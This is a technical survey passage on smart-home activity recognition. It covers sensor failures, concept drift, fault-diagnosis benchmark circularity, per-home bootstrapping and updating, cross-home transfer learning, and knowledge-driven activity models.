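Seasons, ageing and most chronic illnesses change the data gradually, so each week looks much like the one before. New furniture or a new resident changes it within a day, making part of what the model learned out of date.

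When a sensor goes silent, engineers call it a *fail-stop* failure. Silence alone doesn't reveal the failure, because most ambient sensors send a message only when something happens. If a resident opens the medicine cabinet on 95% of days, two silent days in a row are suspicious, because they would happen by chance only 0.25% of the time. A guest bathroom used one day in three would have to stay silent for about 15 days to be equally suspicious. A sensor that keeps sending wrong messages can go unnoticed for even longer.

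### How often sensors fail in real homes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Successful Residential Sensing Deployments*, by Hnat, Srinivasan and colleagues at the University of Virginia, describes installing large sensing systems in more than 20 homes. They warn that small installations can be deceptively easy. Their systems averaged about one sensor failure a day.

How often a single home would have a failure depends on how many sensors were running in total. If there were 300, each would fail about once in ten months, and a home with 30 sensors would have a failure every ten days. If each repair took two weeks, it would have an average of 1.4 broken sensors at any time. At least one would be broken about three-quarters of the time, so a recognizer trained with every sensor working would usually lack data from at least one.

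The group broke down the root causes of failures in four homes. Disconnected plugs caused more failures than dead batteries in all four, by 474 to 168 in one of them, which suggests that batteries aren't the main problem. Gateway outages caused about half the failures in one home and none in another. When the gateway goes down, all the home's sensor data stops, so the outage is easy to notice.

Which home needs a repair visit first depends more on which sensors have failed than on how many. A dead hall detector between two working ones has little effect on the recognizer, but a dead contact sensor on the medicine cabinet removes its best evidence that someone took a pill.

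### Detecting a change

One way to detect drift is to monitor the recognizer's errors. If its error rate was $p_0$ at installation, and it is $\hat p$ on the $n$ labels that someone has checked recently, the program can calculate

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

and raise an alarm when $z$ reaches, say, 3. Suppose the error rate rises from 20% to 32%. The program then needs about 100 checked labels to be that sure, which takes 50 days if the resident answers two questions a day. Someone who has fallen ill may stop answering.

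The other way is to compare the sensor data from two periods, which needs no labels. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are sensor $i$'s shares of all events in the two periods, a simple measure of the difference is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The measure is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two periods have no active sensors in common. Ye and colleagues describe a detector that works on a similar principle. It signals drift when the frequencies in a histogram change, but it doesn't repair the model. Two of the other methods they compare do adapt, but need feedback and some newly labelled data when drift occurs.

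Comparing a home's data from this week with last week's can reveal a moved sensor but will probably miss ageing. Comparing this June with last June removes most of the seasonal effect, but it requires a year of data, which is more than the Aruba, Milan or Cairo datasets contain.

Comparing sensor data can also miss the changes that harm a recognizer most. If the woman with the bad back already spent her evenings on the sofa, eating dinner there adds very few living-room events. $D$ therefore stays close to zero, even though the model mislabels every dinner.

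### A fault, a habit or an illness

Suppose a home normally produces 1,000 motion events a day: 200 in the bedroom, 100 in the bathroom, 400 in the kitchen and 300 in the living room. One month the kitchen count halves and the others stay the same. The kitchen's share falls from 40% to 25%, and the living room's rises from 30% to 37.5% even though its count hasn't changed. This gives a $D$ of 0.15.

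The same four counts can have several causes. The kitchen detector may be dropping half its messages, or the resident's daughter may have started bringing cooked dinners. The resident may also be losing her appetite or finding it hard to follow a recipe, which are the changes her family installed the system to notice.

*Ambient Sensors for Elderly Care and Independent Living* describes how Wang and colleagues (2012) mapped older people's activity levels at different times and measured the differences between maps to detect early changes in health. The differences ranged from 0.30 to 0.52. An engineer maintaining a recognizer could treat the same differences as a sign that the model needs retraining.

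Data from other sensors can often show whether the hardware is at fault. *FailureSense* (Munir and Stankovic, 2014) uses the use of electrical appliances to detect sensors that have stopped working, been moved or had their view blocked. If the kettle comes on as often as before but the kitchen detector no longer fires around the same time, the detector is the likely problem. If the kettle, the fridge door and the detector all become less active together, the resident has probably changed her behaviour.

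*Design of transient sensor anomaly detection machine learning algorithm*, a report from the European research programme ITEA, points out that FailureSense models each sensor separately and doesn't represent the relationships among them. Another method, CLEAN, groups similar events into clusters and flags any event too far from all of them. According to the report, CLEAN detects only specific anomalous events and misses sporadic ones. It also seems poorly suited to detecting a dead battery, because it can't measure the distance of an event that never arrives.

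Even with perfect fault detection, the program couldn't distinguish the daughter's dinners from a loss of appetite. Hiremath (2025) argues in *Deriving Bespoke Human Activity Recognition Systems for Smart Homes* that judging changes in routine takes contextual information beyond the sensor events. In this case, one phone call would supply that information. A caller could also ask about regular visitors, who can mask a decline by doing the cooking.

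### The 2026 audit of fault diagnosis

Researchers need recordings with fault labels that someone has verified to measure how well software diagnoses faults. The recordings from the ten CASAS homes hh101 to hh110 have no such labels. *A Reproducible Benchmark-Validity Audit and Calibration Study for Cross-Home Fault Diagnosis* (August 2026) examines what happens when researchers use rules to create the labels instead.

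The team cut the recordings into 45,969 episodes of 50 events each. One rule labelled an episode "sensor degradation" if a single sensor fired repeatedly at intervals of about two seconds. Another labelled an episode "occupancy conflict" if there was motion between the resident leaving home and coming back. A third rule covered outside doors opening between 2 and 4 a.m., but it matched only three episodes, so the team left it out of the main results.

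The classifiers trained on nine homes and diagnosed the tenth. They received 13 general features, such as the number of events in each room, and three that encoded the rules, such as a count of two-second bursts. The table gives the F1 scores for gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees.

| Features | Macro F1 | Sensor degradation | Occupancy conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 0.936 | 0.978 | 0.935 |
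| Without the burst count | 0.598 | 0.282 | 0.802 |
| Without the count of motion while away | 0.703 | 0.992 | 0.154 |
| The 13 general features | 0.383 | 0.274 | 0.109 |
| All 16, with shuffled training labels | 0.263 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The classifier's high F1 of 0.936 in unseen homes came mostly from recovering the rules that produced the labels. Without the three features those rules use, its score fell most of the way to chance, which is about 0.27 for a program that always answers "normal". The score fell in all ten homes, by between 0.30 and 0.67. A random forest and logistic regression also scored above 0.92 with the rule features and below 0.39 without them.

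This doesn't show that faults are impossible to diagnose across homes, because the general features contain no information about the time between events. Without the burst count, even a very good classifier would struggle to find two-second bursts.

The labels may not describe faults. The burst rule marks 31.7% of episodes as degraded, a high share for working homes. CASAS detectors send OFF 1.25 seconds after the last movement, so a person moving under one might well produce regular bursts. Motion recorded while the resident is out could come from a cleaner, a pet, or the resident herself if the label for her return is missing.

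The team found the same circularity in household power data, where macro F1 fell from 0.963 to 0.445. When they made up an arbitrary rule based on the power used by a fridge and a furnace, the classifier scored 0.980 on that too.

Another test used a simulated heating and cooling unit, in which the faults are known because the simulation created them. When whole simulated scenarios were absent from training, macro F1 fell from 0.840 to 0.332, and the gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.029 to 0.372. A confidence threshold that works in familiar conditions could therefore let through many wrong diagnoses in new ones.

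### Starting from nothing in a new home

If every home is different and keeps changing, it may make more sense to build a recognizer in each home than to use one trained elsewhere. *The Lifespan of Human Activity Recognition Systems for Smart Homes* (Hiremath and Plötz, 2023) divides this work into phases, starting with a rough first version and then updating it for as long as the resident lives there. Hiremath, Nishimura and colleagues built that first version in *Bootstrapping Human Activity Recognition Systems for Smart Homes from Scratch* (2022), and Hiremath's dissertation gives the details.

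For the first two weeks, the system only records sensor events. It splits the stream into windows of 20 events and trains BERT, a type of language model, to predict the 15% of events that are hidden. The trained model turns similar windows into similar lists of numbers, which the system groups into ten clusters called *action units*. In Aruba, one cluster consists of movement in the office and another of movement in the kitchen.

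During the next two weeks, the system looks for sequences of action units that recur at least five times and asks the resident what she was doing. Two or three office units in a row meant "work". The system discards sequences that mostly fall under "Other", and the recognizer starts running after four weeks.

In Aruba, the system detected 94% of the later instances of sleeping, 85% of work, 72% of relaxing and 56% of meal preparation, which is impressive given that it had asked about only a small set of recurring patterns. It missed all 178 instances of eating because no sequence had become a reliable sign of eating. In Milan, it detected 91% of sleep and 81% of kitchen activity, but none of the 24 instances of taking medicine.

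These rates count only what the system found and missed, so false reports don't lower them. On one day in Milan, the system reported dining-room activity three times although the annotations contain none. The tests also used the existing annotation file in place of a resident, so the system got an immediate answer to every question.

### Updating the model every two weeks

In *Maintenance Required*, Hiremath and Plötz (2024) update this first system every two weeks, using all the data so far. Each update searches for new sequences for the resident to name. It also trains a second network to fill the gaps between detections. That network first learns from altered copies of unlabelled windows, much as Kim and Lee's CLAN does, and then uses the first system's predictions as labels.

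The table shows how much of each activity the models found, measured in action units and calculated from the published averages. Each test period lasts about two weeks.

| Activity | First model, first period | First model, third period | Updated model, third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aruba, meal preparation | 55% | 47% | 62% |
| Aruba, sleeping | 73% | 58% | 79% |
| Milan, kitchen activity | 85% | 3% | 23% |
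| Milan, reading | 77% | 1% | 43% |
| Milan, sleeping | 1% | 0% | 17% |

Taken at face value, the Milan rows show a model working much less well in its own training home as that home changed. Kitchen activity had already fallen to 1% by the second period, and the updates recovered only a fraction of the loss.

Concept drift probably doesn't explain this drop. People don't change how they use a kitchen that completely in two weeks, and keeping the days in order lowered the scores of Liu and colleagues' models by only 2 to 10 points in the same home. The figures also don't fit Hiremath's dissertation, where the first system detected 353 of 435 kitchen activities (81%) over the whole period after it went live. The dissertation's test was easier because near misses counted as detections, but a model that finds almost nothing after the first two weeks couldn't get close to 81%. The score for sleep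 in Milan started at 1%, so it could hardly fall. A difference in how the two studies ran or scored the first model seems a likelier explanation.

The Aruba results are more believable. By the third period, the first model found less of the meal preparation, sleeping and relaxing. The updates more than made up for this in meal preparation and sleeping, but relaxing, which had fallen from 74% to 60%, recovered only to 63%. Not every update helped, since the second model found 42% of the third period's meal preparation, compared with 47% for the first.

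The gains may come from more training data rather than from keeping up with change, though. By the third period, the updated model had trained on eight weeks of data and the first model on four, so the updated model might have done better even if the resident's habits had stayed the same. A third model, trained on as much data as the updated one but from an earlier period, would separate the two effects. The score again ignores false reports, so filling gaps with extra labels tends to raise it. The published Aruba tests stop after week 10 of a recording that runs from November to June, so they don't cover spring or summer.

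Hiremath and Plötz assume that the first system names activities correctly and only gets their start and end wrong. When it gets the name wrong, the second network learns the error. In Aruba, the first system labelled "respirate" as work, because both happen in the office and "respirate" is rare. Each update could make the recognizer more confident in labelling a possible sign of breathing trouble as work.

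### Asking the resident and keeping old data

Residents can correct such errors, but only if the system asks about the right events. *Active learning* chooses the questions whose answers should help most. A common rule is to ask about the windows with the highest entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_a P(a \mid x)\log_2 P(a \mid x)$$

With four activities, $H$ runs from 0, when the model gives one activity a probability of 1, to 2, when it gives all four the same probability. For the dinner on the sofa, $H$ is about 0.96, so a program that asks only about the most uncertain windows may never ask about it. After a change in habits, a model can give a fairly high probability to the wrong activity. Adding a few randomly chosen questions would help find such cases, but it would also mean asking about many windows that the model already labels correctly.

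Residents also have to tolerate questions about their activities for years. *A Dialogue-Based Interface for Active Learning of Activities of Daily Living* (2022) collects labels through conversation in ordinary language and reports that this could be user-friendly.

A network retrained only on newly labeled data can also lose what it learned earlier, so a model updated all summer may have to relearn winter evenings in November. *Continual learning* methods try to prevent this, for example by mixing in stored older examples or by limiting how far the network can change. Much of this research is on wearables, and *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (2026) cites phone and smartwatch recordings. Those results may not carry over to ceiling detectors, because new furniture can change what a detector picks up without changing how a watch is worn.

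Keeping all the old data can also be a mistake. In a side experiment in the August 2026 audit, combining data from other homes with a small labelled sample from Aruba lowered macro F1 by 0.093. Training on the other homes first and then on Aruba avoided the loss. Data from before a new resident moved in could do similar harm, so the date of a sudden change is worth recording.

Updates can also hide a resident's slow decline. Suppose a resident's bathroom visits rise from one a night to four over six months. A program that compares each fortnight with the one before would find an increase of about a quarter of a visit each time, well within normal variation. Comparing with the first month makes the rise obvious, but if an update in month four made the recognizer better at detecting bathroom visits, some of the measured increase comes from the software. Reprocessing the first month's data with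 the newest model would help show how much.

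## Mapping sensors and features from one home to another

Hiremath's recognizer, which starts from nothing in each home, needs four weeks of data before it begins to work. *Transfer learning* reuses labelled data from other homes to shorten that wait. This usually means matching sensors in the new home to corresponding ones in the old home. In a test on 18 flats, the best classical method used one labelled day from the new flat and a month of labels from each of the others. It beat a model trained on most of a month of the new flat's labels. Matching sensors worked much less well without any labels from the new flat. Almost all the tests stayed within one project, so they are weak evidence about homes with other hardware.

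### What the new home has to supply

Some methods need nothing from the target home, some need a few days of unlabelled events, and some need labels.

*Knowledge transfer in activity recognition using sensor profile* argues that a practical system should not require even unlabelled data from the new home. Its method learns from a laboratory home and matches sensors between the two homes using profiles based on background knowledge, which an installer could supply before the resident moves in. But *A user-guided personalization methodology to facilitate new smart home occupancy* reports that Chiang and colleagues found too little knowledge carried over without any data from the target home, and that a small number of labels helped. It also describes a questionnaire method in which Azkune and colleagues asked residents how they did their daily activities and generated artificial labelled days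 from the answers. If a resident said he ate at the table but usually ate on the sofa, the model would learn the wrong place for meals.

Collecting unlabelled events only requires waiting. *Model-Agnostic Structural Transfer Learning for Cross-Domain Autonomous Activity Recognition* describes a program that uses data from a fully labelled source home to label these events automatically. According to the paper, if the two homes have different activities, the program also needs some labels from the target home.

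Labels are the most useful information and take the most work to produce. Rashidi and Cook report in *Activity Recognition Based on Home to Home Transfer Learning* that an expert needed at least an hour to label a single day of data.

### Hand mapping and learned priors

In the simplest method, a person assigns each sensor to a room or function, as Cook did with room labels in 2010. *A Reproducible Benchmark-Validity Audit and Calibration Study for Cross-Home Fault Diagnosis* (August 2026) treats it as established that such descriptions carry over between homes in ways that raw sensor names don't.

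If every installer uses the same list of rooms, each home needs only one mapping, from its sensors to those rooms. Eighteen homes then need 18 mappings, not one for each of the 306 ordered pairs of source and target homes. Feuz and Cook therefore seem too pessimistic when they object, in *Heterogeneous Transfer Learning for Activity Recognition using Heuristic Search Techniques*, that someone has to define a mapping for every pair of homes.

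Van Kasteren and colleagues extended hand mapping in *Transferring knowledge of activity recognition across sensor networks* (2010). They described sensors by shared features, then used labelled data from several homes to learn a *prior* (a starting estimate that new data can correct) for the new home's model.

A prior works like a set of imaginary examples. Suppose kitchen motion appeared in about 90% of cooking windows in the source homes, and the prior counts as 20 windows, 18 with motion and 2 without. If $k$ of the first $n$ cooking windows in the new home contain kitchen motion, the new estimate is

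$$\hat p = \frac{18 + k}{20 + n}$$

In a home where the detector has a poor view of the stove, 4 of the first 10 cooking windows might contain motion, which lowers the estimated share of cooking windows with motion to 73%. After 200 cooking windows, 80 of them with motion, the estimate is 45%, and the data from the source homes barely affects it. If the new home has no labels, the program must infer which windows show cooking before counting them, so an early mistake can cause later ones.

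The team tested the method on recordings from three homes and reported good performance in a home with little or no labelled data. The method depends on people to choose the shared features, which can be a poor match for a home with a very different room layout or set of sensors.

### Matching activities and sensors together

Rashidi and Cook's method starts from room names but can revise the matches between sensors. It condenses all the source home's examples of an activity into one *template*, which records the usual start times, duration, rooms and most informative sensors. In the target home, which has no labels, it cuts the event stream wherever the room changes and groups similar pieces into templates.

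The program then compares the templates from the two homes. Their similarity is the average of four scores, for start time, duration, rooms and sensors. A pair of sensors starts with a match of 1 if both are in the same kind of room and 0 if not. After that, the program updates the two sets of matches in turn:

$$m_{pq} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,m_{pq} + \alpha \times \text{average } M_{ij}$$

$$M_{ij} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,M_{ij} + \alpha \times \text{average of the best } m_{pq}$$

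Here $m_{pq}$ is the match between sensors $p$ and $q$, $M_{ij}$ is the match between activities $i$ and $j$, and $\alpha$ sets how fast these values change. The first average covers the activities that use the two sensors. The second covers the sensors in activity $i$, each paired with its best match in activity $j$.

Suppose one resident keeps her pills in the kitchen and another keeps his in the bathroom. The cabinets are in different rooms, so their match starts at 0. Both people take their pills at 8 a.m. and need half a minute, so the activities match on two of the four scores and their match starts at 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the cabinets' match rises to 0.25 in the first round, and both matches settle at about a third. The program can therefore connect two cabinets that would not be matched by room alone.

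Rashidi and Cook tested this on three flats from their own project, using three months of labelled data from the source flat and only three days of unlabelled data from the target. The program correctly labelled 83% of the target's templates in a transfer from the largest flat to a smaller one, and 67% in a less favourable transfer. It had found only seven or eight templates in each flat, so a single template changes the score by 12 to 14 percentage points, and the gap between 83% and 67% is about one template.

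These figures are also shares of templates, not of events or hours. The study doesn't compare the method with plain room names or with a model that uses no transfer, so the gain from the updating is unknown.

Condensing the activities can also remove some of them entirely. The program cut the number of sensors per template from 32 to about two on average. In two of the flats, eating happened in such irregular places that the program kept no sensors for it and dropped the activity. It also dropped taking medicine from one flat. Rashidi and Cook present this as a way to avoid mapping very irregular activities, but eating and taking medicine are probably the two that a nurse would most want to track.

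### Matching sensors by their behaviour

Feuz (2014), in *Preparing Smart Environments for Life in the Wild*, tried to do without room names altogether. *Feature-space remapping* assigns each target sensor to the source sensor that behaves most like it, then runs the source home's classifier unchanged. The fastest version that uses labels works like this:

1. For every source sensor, calculate its average value during each activity.
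2. Do the same for every target sensor, using one labelled day.
3. Score the similarity of each target sensor $y$ to each source sensor $x$.
4. Map each target sensor to the source sensor with the highest score. Several may share one.
5. Add together the values of target sensors that share a source sensor, and give the totals to the source home's classifier.

The score in step 3 is

$$S_{xy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a}\left(1 - \frac{|E(x \mid a) - E(y \mid a)|}{\text{largest value for } a \text{ in either home}}\right)$$

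where $N$ is the number of activities and $E(x \mid a)$ is the average value of sensor $x$ during activity $a$. If a sensor's value is just 1 or 0, for motion or no motion, this average is the share of the activity's windows that contain motion. Homes A and B from the two-dinners example already have such shares. Home B has three sensors, and its resident eats on the sofa 70% of the time. Suppose one labelled day gives these shares:

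| Activity | Sensor 1 (dining room) | Sensor 2 (kitchen) | Sensor 3 (living room) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Cooking | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Eating | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Relaxing | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The program doesn't know the rooms in brackets. To compare sensor 3 with home A's dining-room detector, it takes the differences for the four activities, which are 0, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.85. Dividing by the largest values and subtracting from 1 gives 1.00, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.11, so the average is 0.72. The full set of scores is:

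| Home B's sensor | A's bedroom | A's bathroom | A's kitchen | A's dining room | A's living room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.67 | **0.84** | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.51 | **1.00** | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.72 | **0.80** |

The program finds the right room for all three sensors without a floor plan. But this works no better than using room names did, so it still labels Tuesday's dinner on the sofa "relaxing".

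Now suppose the resident watches television in the bedroom, and the living-room share for relaxing is only 0.30. Sensor 3 then scores 0.89 with A's dining room and 0.63 with A's living room, so the program maps the sofa to the dining table. After a correction for how often he eats and cooks, it labels Tuesday's dinner "eating". Feuz says remapping can work better than matching by room name because residents do the same thing in different rooms. But it works only if the room has one main use. Each target sensor gets just one partner, so a sofa used for both meals and television can be matched to only one of those uses.

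Feuz also tried slower searches, because matching sensors one by one can miss a better combination. Two homes with 29 sensors each allow about $7 \times 10^{42}$ mappings if sensors can be left unmatched. A genetic algorithm started with 118 random mappings and, over 100 generations, recombined the ones that gave the best results on the labelled target data.

Without target labels, the program compares other statistics, such as each sensor's events per hour, its average time of day and the chance that the next event comes from the same sensor. These are much less informative. In Feuz's short example from one morning, the next event came from the same sensor 76% of the time for one detector and 72% for another, although one of the two had been active since before 4 a.m. and the other mostly after 8.

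### Eighteen flats in one building

Feuz tested remapping on 18 flats in an assisted-living facility, each with one resident, 17 to 39 motion and door sensors, and a month of labels. Pairing each flat as a source with every other flat as a target gave 306 transfers. All the scores were low because the classifier had to label a continuous stream with 37 activity labels, many of which overlapped, such as "cook" and "cook breakfast". "Other" made up 28% of the data, so a classifier that always answered "other" would score roughly 28%.

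The table compares several versions with hand mapping by room and with a naive Bayes model trained in the target flat itself.

| Source data | Target labels | Compared with room names | Compared with the flat's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flat, remapped | one day | as good or better | worse |
| All other flats, remapped, majority vote | one day | about the same | worse |
| All other flats, remapped, stacked | one day | better | better |
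| All other flats, remapped without labels, majority vote | none | worse | worse |

Matching the room names is a modest result, because an installer could write down the rooms of 29 sensors in a few minutes, while labelling a day of data takes an hour or more. With only one source flat, remapping did better than a model trained on the target flat's own labels when there was less than a day of them, but the local model was ahead with more than a day.

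The most impressive result came from *stacking*, which feeds the outputs of all the source classifiers into another classifier, here trained on the single labelled day. Each source classifier comes from a different flat, unlike those in Cook's 2010 ensemble. The stacked classifier can learn that flat 7's model is reliable about sleep and useless about cooking, which a majority vote can't. It beat the target flat's own model, even though that model had about 20 days of labels to train on under three-fold cross-validation. Most of the improvement came from the first seven source flats.

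The gain may not come from knowledge about other people's homes. The stacked model has two layers and was compared with a single naive Bayes classifier, so part of the gain may come from its greater flexibility. In Feuz's other experiment, on newsgroup posts, a classifier trained to separate, for example, recreation from political talk learned to separate computing from science after its words were remapped. Accuracy averaged up to 73%, compared with 50% to 60% without remapping. Knowing about recreation can't help much with computing, so most of that gain must come from the target labels that guided the mapping. Stacking the same 17 classifiers with randomly shuffled sensor mappings would show how much of the gain in the flats has the same explanation.

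### Sensor embeddings

An *embedding* is a sensor's position in an abstract space like the one that Wang and Cook's tracker learns. A classifier could learn that activity in one region of the space means cooking. But if a program learns the positions separately in two homes, the two spaces have unrelated axes, so the kitchen sensors might be at the top of one and the bottom of the other.

If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the positions of matching items, *Procrustes analysis* finds the rotation or reflection $Q$ and the scale $k$ that bring them closest together:

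$$\min_{k,\,Q}\; \lVert X - k\,Y Q \rVert^2$$

This method needs some known matches to start from. Feuz applied it to two sets of sensors in the same home, where simultaneous readings supply the matches. Two different homes have no simultaneous readings, so Feuz rules out the method for transfer between them. An installer could supply a few matches by hand, such as the front door, the bed and the toilet, but a space with ten dimensions needs about ten.

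Without anchors, the positions may not be enough. In Nora and Tom's home, every room opens onto the hall, so the kitchen and bathroom detectors have the same neighbour. An embedding based only on neighbours can't distinguish them.

Sensors that watch the same home at the same time do allow a simpler kind of transfer, which would suit a resident whose old sensors are due for replacement. The old recognizer labels events for a few weeks while both sets are running, and the new one learns from those labels. Feuz also worked out how accurate the new recognizer can be without checking any of its answers. If the old one is right a share $p$ of the time and the two agree a share $q$ of the time, the new one's accuracy $r$ satisfies

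$$p + q - 1 \;\le\; r \;\le\; 1 - |p - q|$$

as long as $p + q$ is above 1. With an old recognizer that is 80% accurate and 90% agreement, the new one is between 70% and 90% accurate.

### Adversarial alignment and activity frequencies

*Adversarial alignment* doesn't pair up sensors at all. It trains three networks together. One turns each window into features, another predicts the activity from those features, and the last tries to guess which home the window came from. The feature network gets a better score when the activity prediction is right and the guess about the home is wrong:

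$$\min_{f,\,c}\;\max_{d}\;\; L_{\text{activity}}(f,c) - \lambda\,L_{\text{home}}(f,d)$$

Here $f$, $c$ and $d$ are the three networks, each $L$ is an error, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the alignment. Only the activity error needs labels, and these can all come from the source home. When $d$ can do no better than chance at telling the homes apart, the windows from both homes have the same overall distribution of features, and the hope is that cooking in one home now has similar features to cooking in the other.

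That hope fails when people divide their time differently. Feuz mentions a resident who sleeps half the day and another who sleeps six hours. If the two homes' features match perfectly, the model has to label 12 hours a day as sleep in both. In the second home, at least six of those hours are something else. So even a classifier that makes no mistakes in the source home gets at least a quarter of the day wrong in the target home. In general,

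$$\text{error in B} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \lvert P_A(a) - P_B(a) \rvert$$

The residents of homes A and B differ mainly in how often they cook and eat, and for them the minimum is 20%. More training makes this worse, because the six hours end up among the sleep windows only once the alignment succeeds.

Other methods that match distributions without labels run the same risk. In their 2024 review, Ye and colleagues describe one that compresses each home's data into the same number of features, measures how much the distributions of each pair of features differ, and pairs the features using the Gale–Shapley algorithm. The resulting matching is stable, meaning that no two features would both fit each other better than their assigned partners. But a feature that is active 30% of the time because of sleep in one home can closely match one that is active 30% of the time because of television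 in another.

Aligning each activity separately avoids the problem in principle, because sleep data from one home is then matched only with sleep data from the other. But without labels from the target home, the program must first guess which windows are sleep, so it can reinforce its own errors, as Cook's self-training can. A few labelled hours could prevent this, which is another reason to ask for them.

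### When source data do harm

*Negative transfer* happens when a model does worse with the source data than it would without them. In the audit's side experiment, for example, pooling data from other homes with a small sample from Aruba lowered macro F1. Negative transfer also occurred in Feuz's newsgroup tests. When the source and target used the same vocabulary, remapping the words gave lower accuracy on one of the five tasks than leaving them unmapped.

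The choice of source home matters a lot. When Feuz picked the best source flat for each target, remapping with one labelled day matched or beat the target's own model. On average, it did not. Finding the best source required the target's labels, so nobody could get this result in practice. Still, it suggests that many of the 306 pairs were poor, and that a good way to choose among them would help more than a better mapping algorithm.

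An engineer could hold back some of the target labels to check whether the source data help, but with one labelled day this check is very weak. The day may contain three meals and one dose of medicine, so a test on the afternoon may include only one medicine event or none. Five or ten labelled days would allow a much better check, but by then the local model in Feuz's tests had already overtaken a single remapped source.

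### Homes from another project

The 18 flats are in one facility and have the same types of sensor. Rashidi and Cook's three flats also belong to one project. These studies test transfer to new rooms and residents, but hardly to new hardware.

Matching sensors by their behaviour could easily fail when homes use different hardware. A CASAS motion detector sends OFF 1.25 seconds after the last movement, so someone cooking for ten minutes may trigger it dozens of times. A detector that stays on for a minute after each movement might send two messages in that time. With the slower detector, Feuz's no-label statistics, such as events per hour and the time between events, would make a busy kitchen look like a little-used guest room. The label-based version should work better if all the detectors in the home are equally slow, because it counts events within windows of ten events, and a slower stream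 only makes each window cover more time. It would still have trouble in a home with both fast and slow sensors. Rescaling each sensor's values could help, but Feuz warns that this can also make clearly unrelated sensors look alike.

Ye, Dobson and Zambonelli (2020) tested *XLearn* across projects, using four recordings made by other teams, with different layouts, sensors and activity labels. XLearn uses a few labels from every home to fill gaps in the others, rather than relying on a fully labelled source home. If one home has examples of "use toilet" and "prepare breakfast" and another has "sleep" and "meal preparation", the aim is to recognize all four in both.

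XLearn represents each interval of 30 or 60 seconds by the share of events that came from each sensor. It uses an ontology, a formal description of how places, objects and activities relate, to translate these shares and the activity labels from one home to another. It then trains a classifier for each home, stacks the classifiers as Feuz did, and updates them all as it labels more data. An earlier version, SLearn, required all the homes to have the same activities, which is realistic only if one organisation runs them all.

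With as few as two training examples from each dataset, XLearn was more accurate than a model trained only on a home's own examples. Sharing can therefore help across projects, at least when labels are extremely scarce. But a model trained on two examples is easy to beat, and in Feuz's flats the benefit of a single source disappeared after a day of labels. XLearn also relies on an ontology for work that remapping was supposed to make unnecessary, so its success doesn't show that matching sensors by behaviour would still work after the same change of hardware.

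Researchers could test this directly with existing recordings, using the 18 flats as sources and van Kasteren's three homes as targets. They would give the stacked model one labelled day from each target and compare it with local models trained on one, five and ten days, keeping the later days for testing. Running the test once with Feuz's mappings and once with plain room names would also show whether the extra hour of labelling is worth it.

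## Activity models written from general knowledge

The sensor-mapping methods all start from labelled data from at least one home. Developers can instead define an activity from general knowledge, such as the fact that making tea takes a kettle, a cup and a tea bag. A program given that definition and the identity of the sensor on the kettle should recognize tea-making on its first day in any home. It shouldn't matter where the kitchen is, when the resident gets up or whether she boils the water before finding a cup. Bouchabou and colleagues give the example of brushing teeth, which people do in different ways but with much the same objects.

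Activity models written from general knowledge work well in homes with sensors on individual objects. In one laboratory flat, a method that used no labelled examples averaged an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for a hidden Markov model trained on labels. These models work much less well in homes with mostly motion detectors, where researchers have used general knowledge to describe the sensors but have still needed labelled data to learn the activities.

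### From a kettle to "making tea"

XLearn uses an ontology to translate between homes, but a program can also reason over one to recognize activities directly. Chen, Nugent and Okeyo, in *An Ontology-Based Hybrid Approach to Activity Modeling for Smart Homes*, define each activity by the actions it requires. Their definition of making tea also covers milk and flavouring, but a simplified version is

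$$\text{MakeDrink} \equiv \exists\,\text{hasContainer}.\text{Container}$$

$$\text{MakeHotDrink} \equiv \text{MakeDrink} \sqcap \exists\,\text{hasHotwater}.\text{HotWater}$$

$$\text{MakeTea} \equiv \text{MakeHotDrink} \sqcap \exists\,\text{hasTeabag}.\text{Tea}$$

The symbol $\sqcap$ means "and", and $\exists\,\text{hasTeabag}.\text{Tea}$ means that some kind of tea fills the "tea bag" slot. The ontology also states that a mug is a container. The installer adds only a list of which sensor is on which object.

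| Event | Slot it fills | Most specific activity that fits |
|---|---|---|
| mug moved | container | making a drink |
| kettle ON | hot water | making a hot drink |
| tea jar OPEN | tea bag | making tea |

At each step, the program builds a description $C$ from the events so far and checks whether it meets every condition in a definition $D$. If it does, $D$ *subsumes* $C$, written $C \sqsubseteq D$. After the first event, the description fits "making a drink", because a mug is a container and making a drink requires only a container. The kettle event then adds hot water to the description, and the jar event adds tea. "Making coffee" never fits, because no event adds coffee. If the next resident drinks tea from a glass, the installer changes the list of sensors but not the definitions.

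Chen, Nugent and Wang built a complete system around this kind of inference in *A Knowledge-Driven Approach to Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2012). In a smart-home laboratory, the system recognized 94.44% of activities and took an average of 2.5 seconds per recognition. *A Knowledge-driven Approach to Composite Activity Recognition in Smart Environments* (2012) reports 100% accuracy on simple activities and 88.26% on composite ones, which include interleaved and concurrent tasks.

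These scores show that the inference works when the sensors match the definitions. They give little evidence of how well it would work in an ordinary home, where objects such as the tea jar have no sensors. Even with such sensors, the program may mistake washing a mug for making a drink, because both fill the container slot.

### Definitions from the web

Writing activity definitions by hand takes time, but web pages already describe activities such as making tea. *Unsupervised Activity Recognition Using Automatically Mined Common Sense* (Wyatt, Philipose and Choudhury) treats sensor data as a stream of words such as "kettle" and "cup", and uses web text to learn which words go with which activity. In a simple version, if 600 of 1,000 pages about making tea mention a kettle, the program estimates that people use a kettle 60% of the time when they make tea.

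Without any labelled sensor data, Wyatt and colleagues' models labelled 42% of the data correctly across 26 activities, compared with the 3.8% expected from random guessing. An accuracy of 42% is too low for a nurse to rely on, but the researchers then used these labels to start training a model on the sensor data itself.

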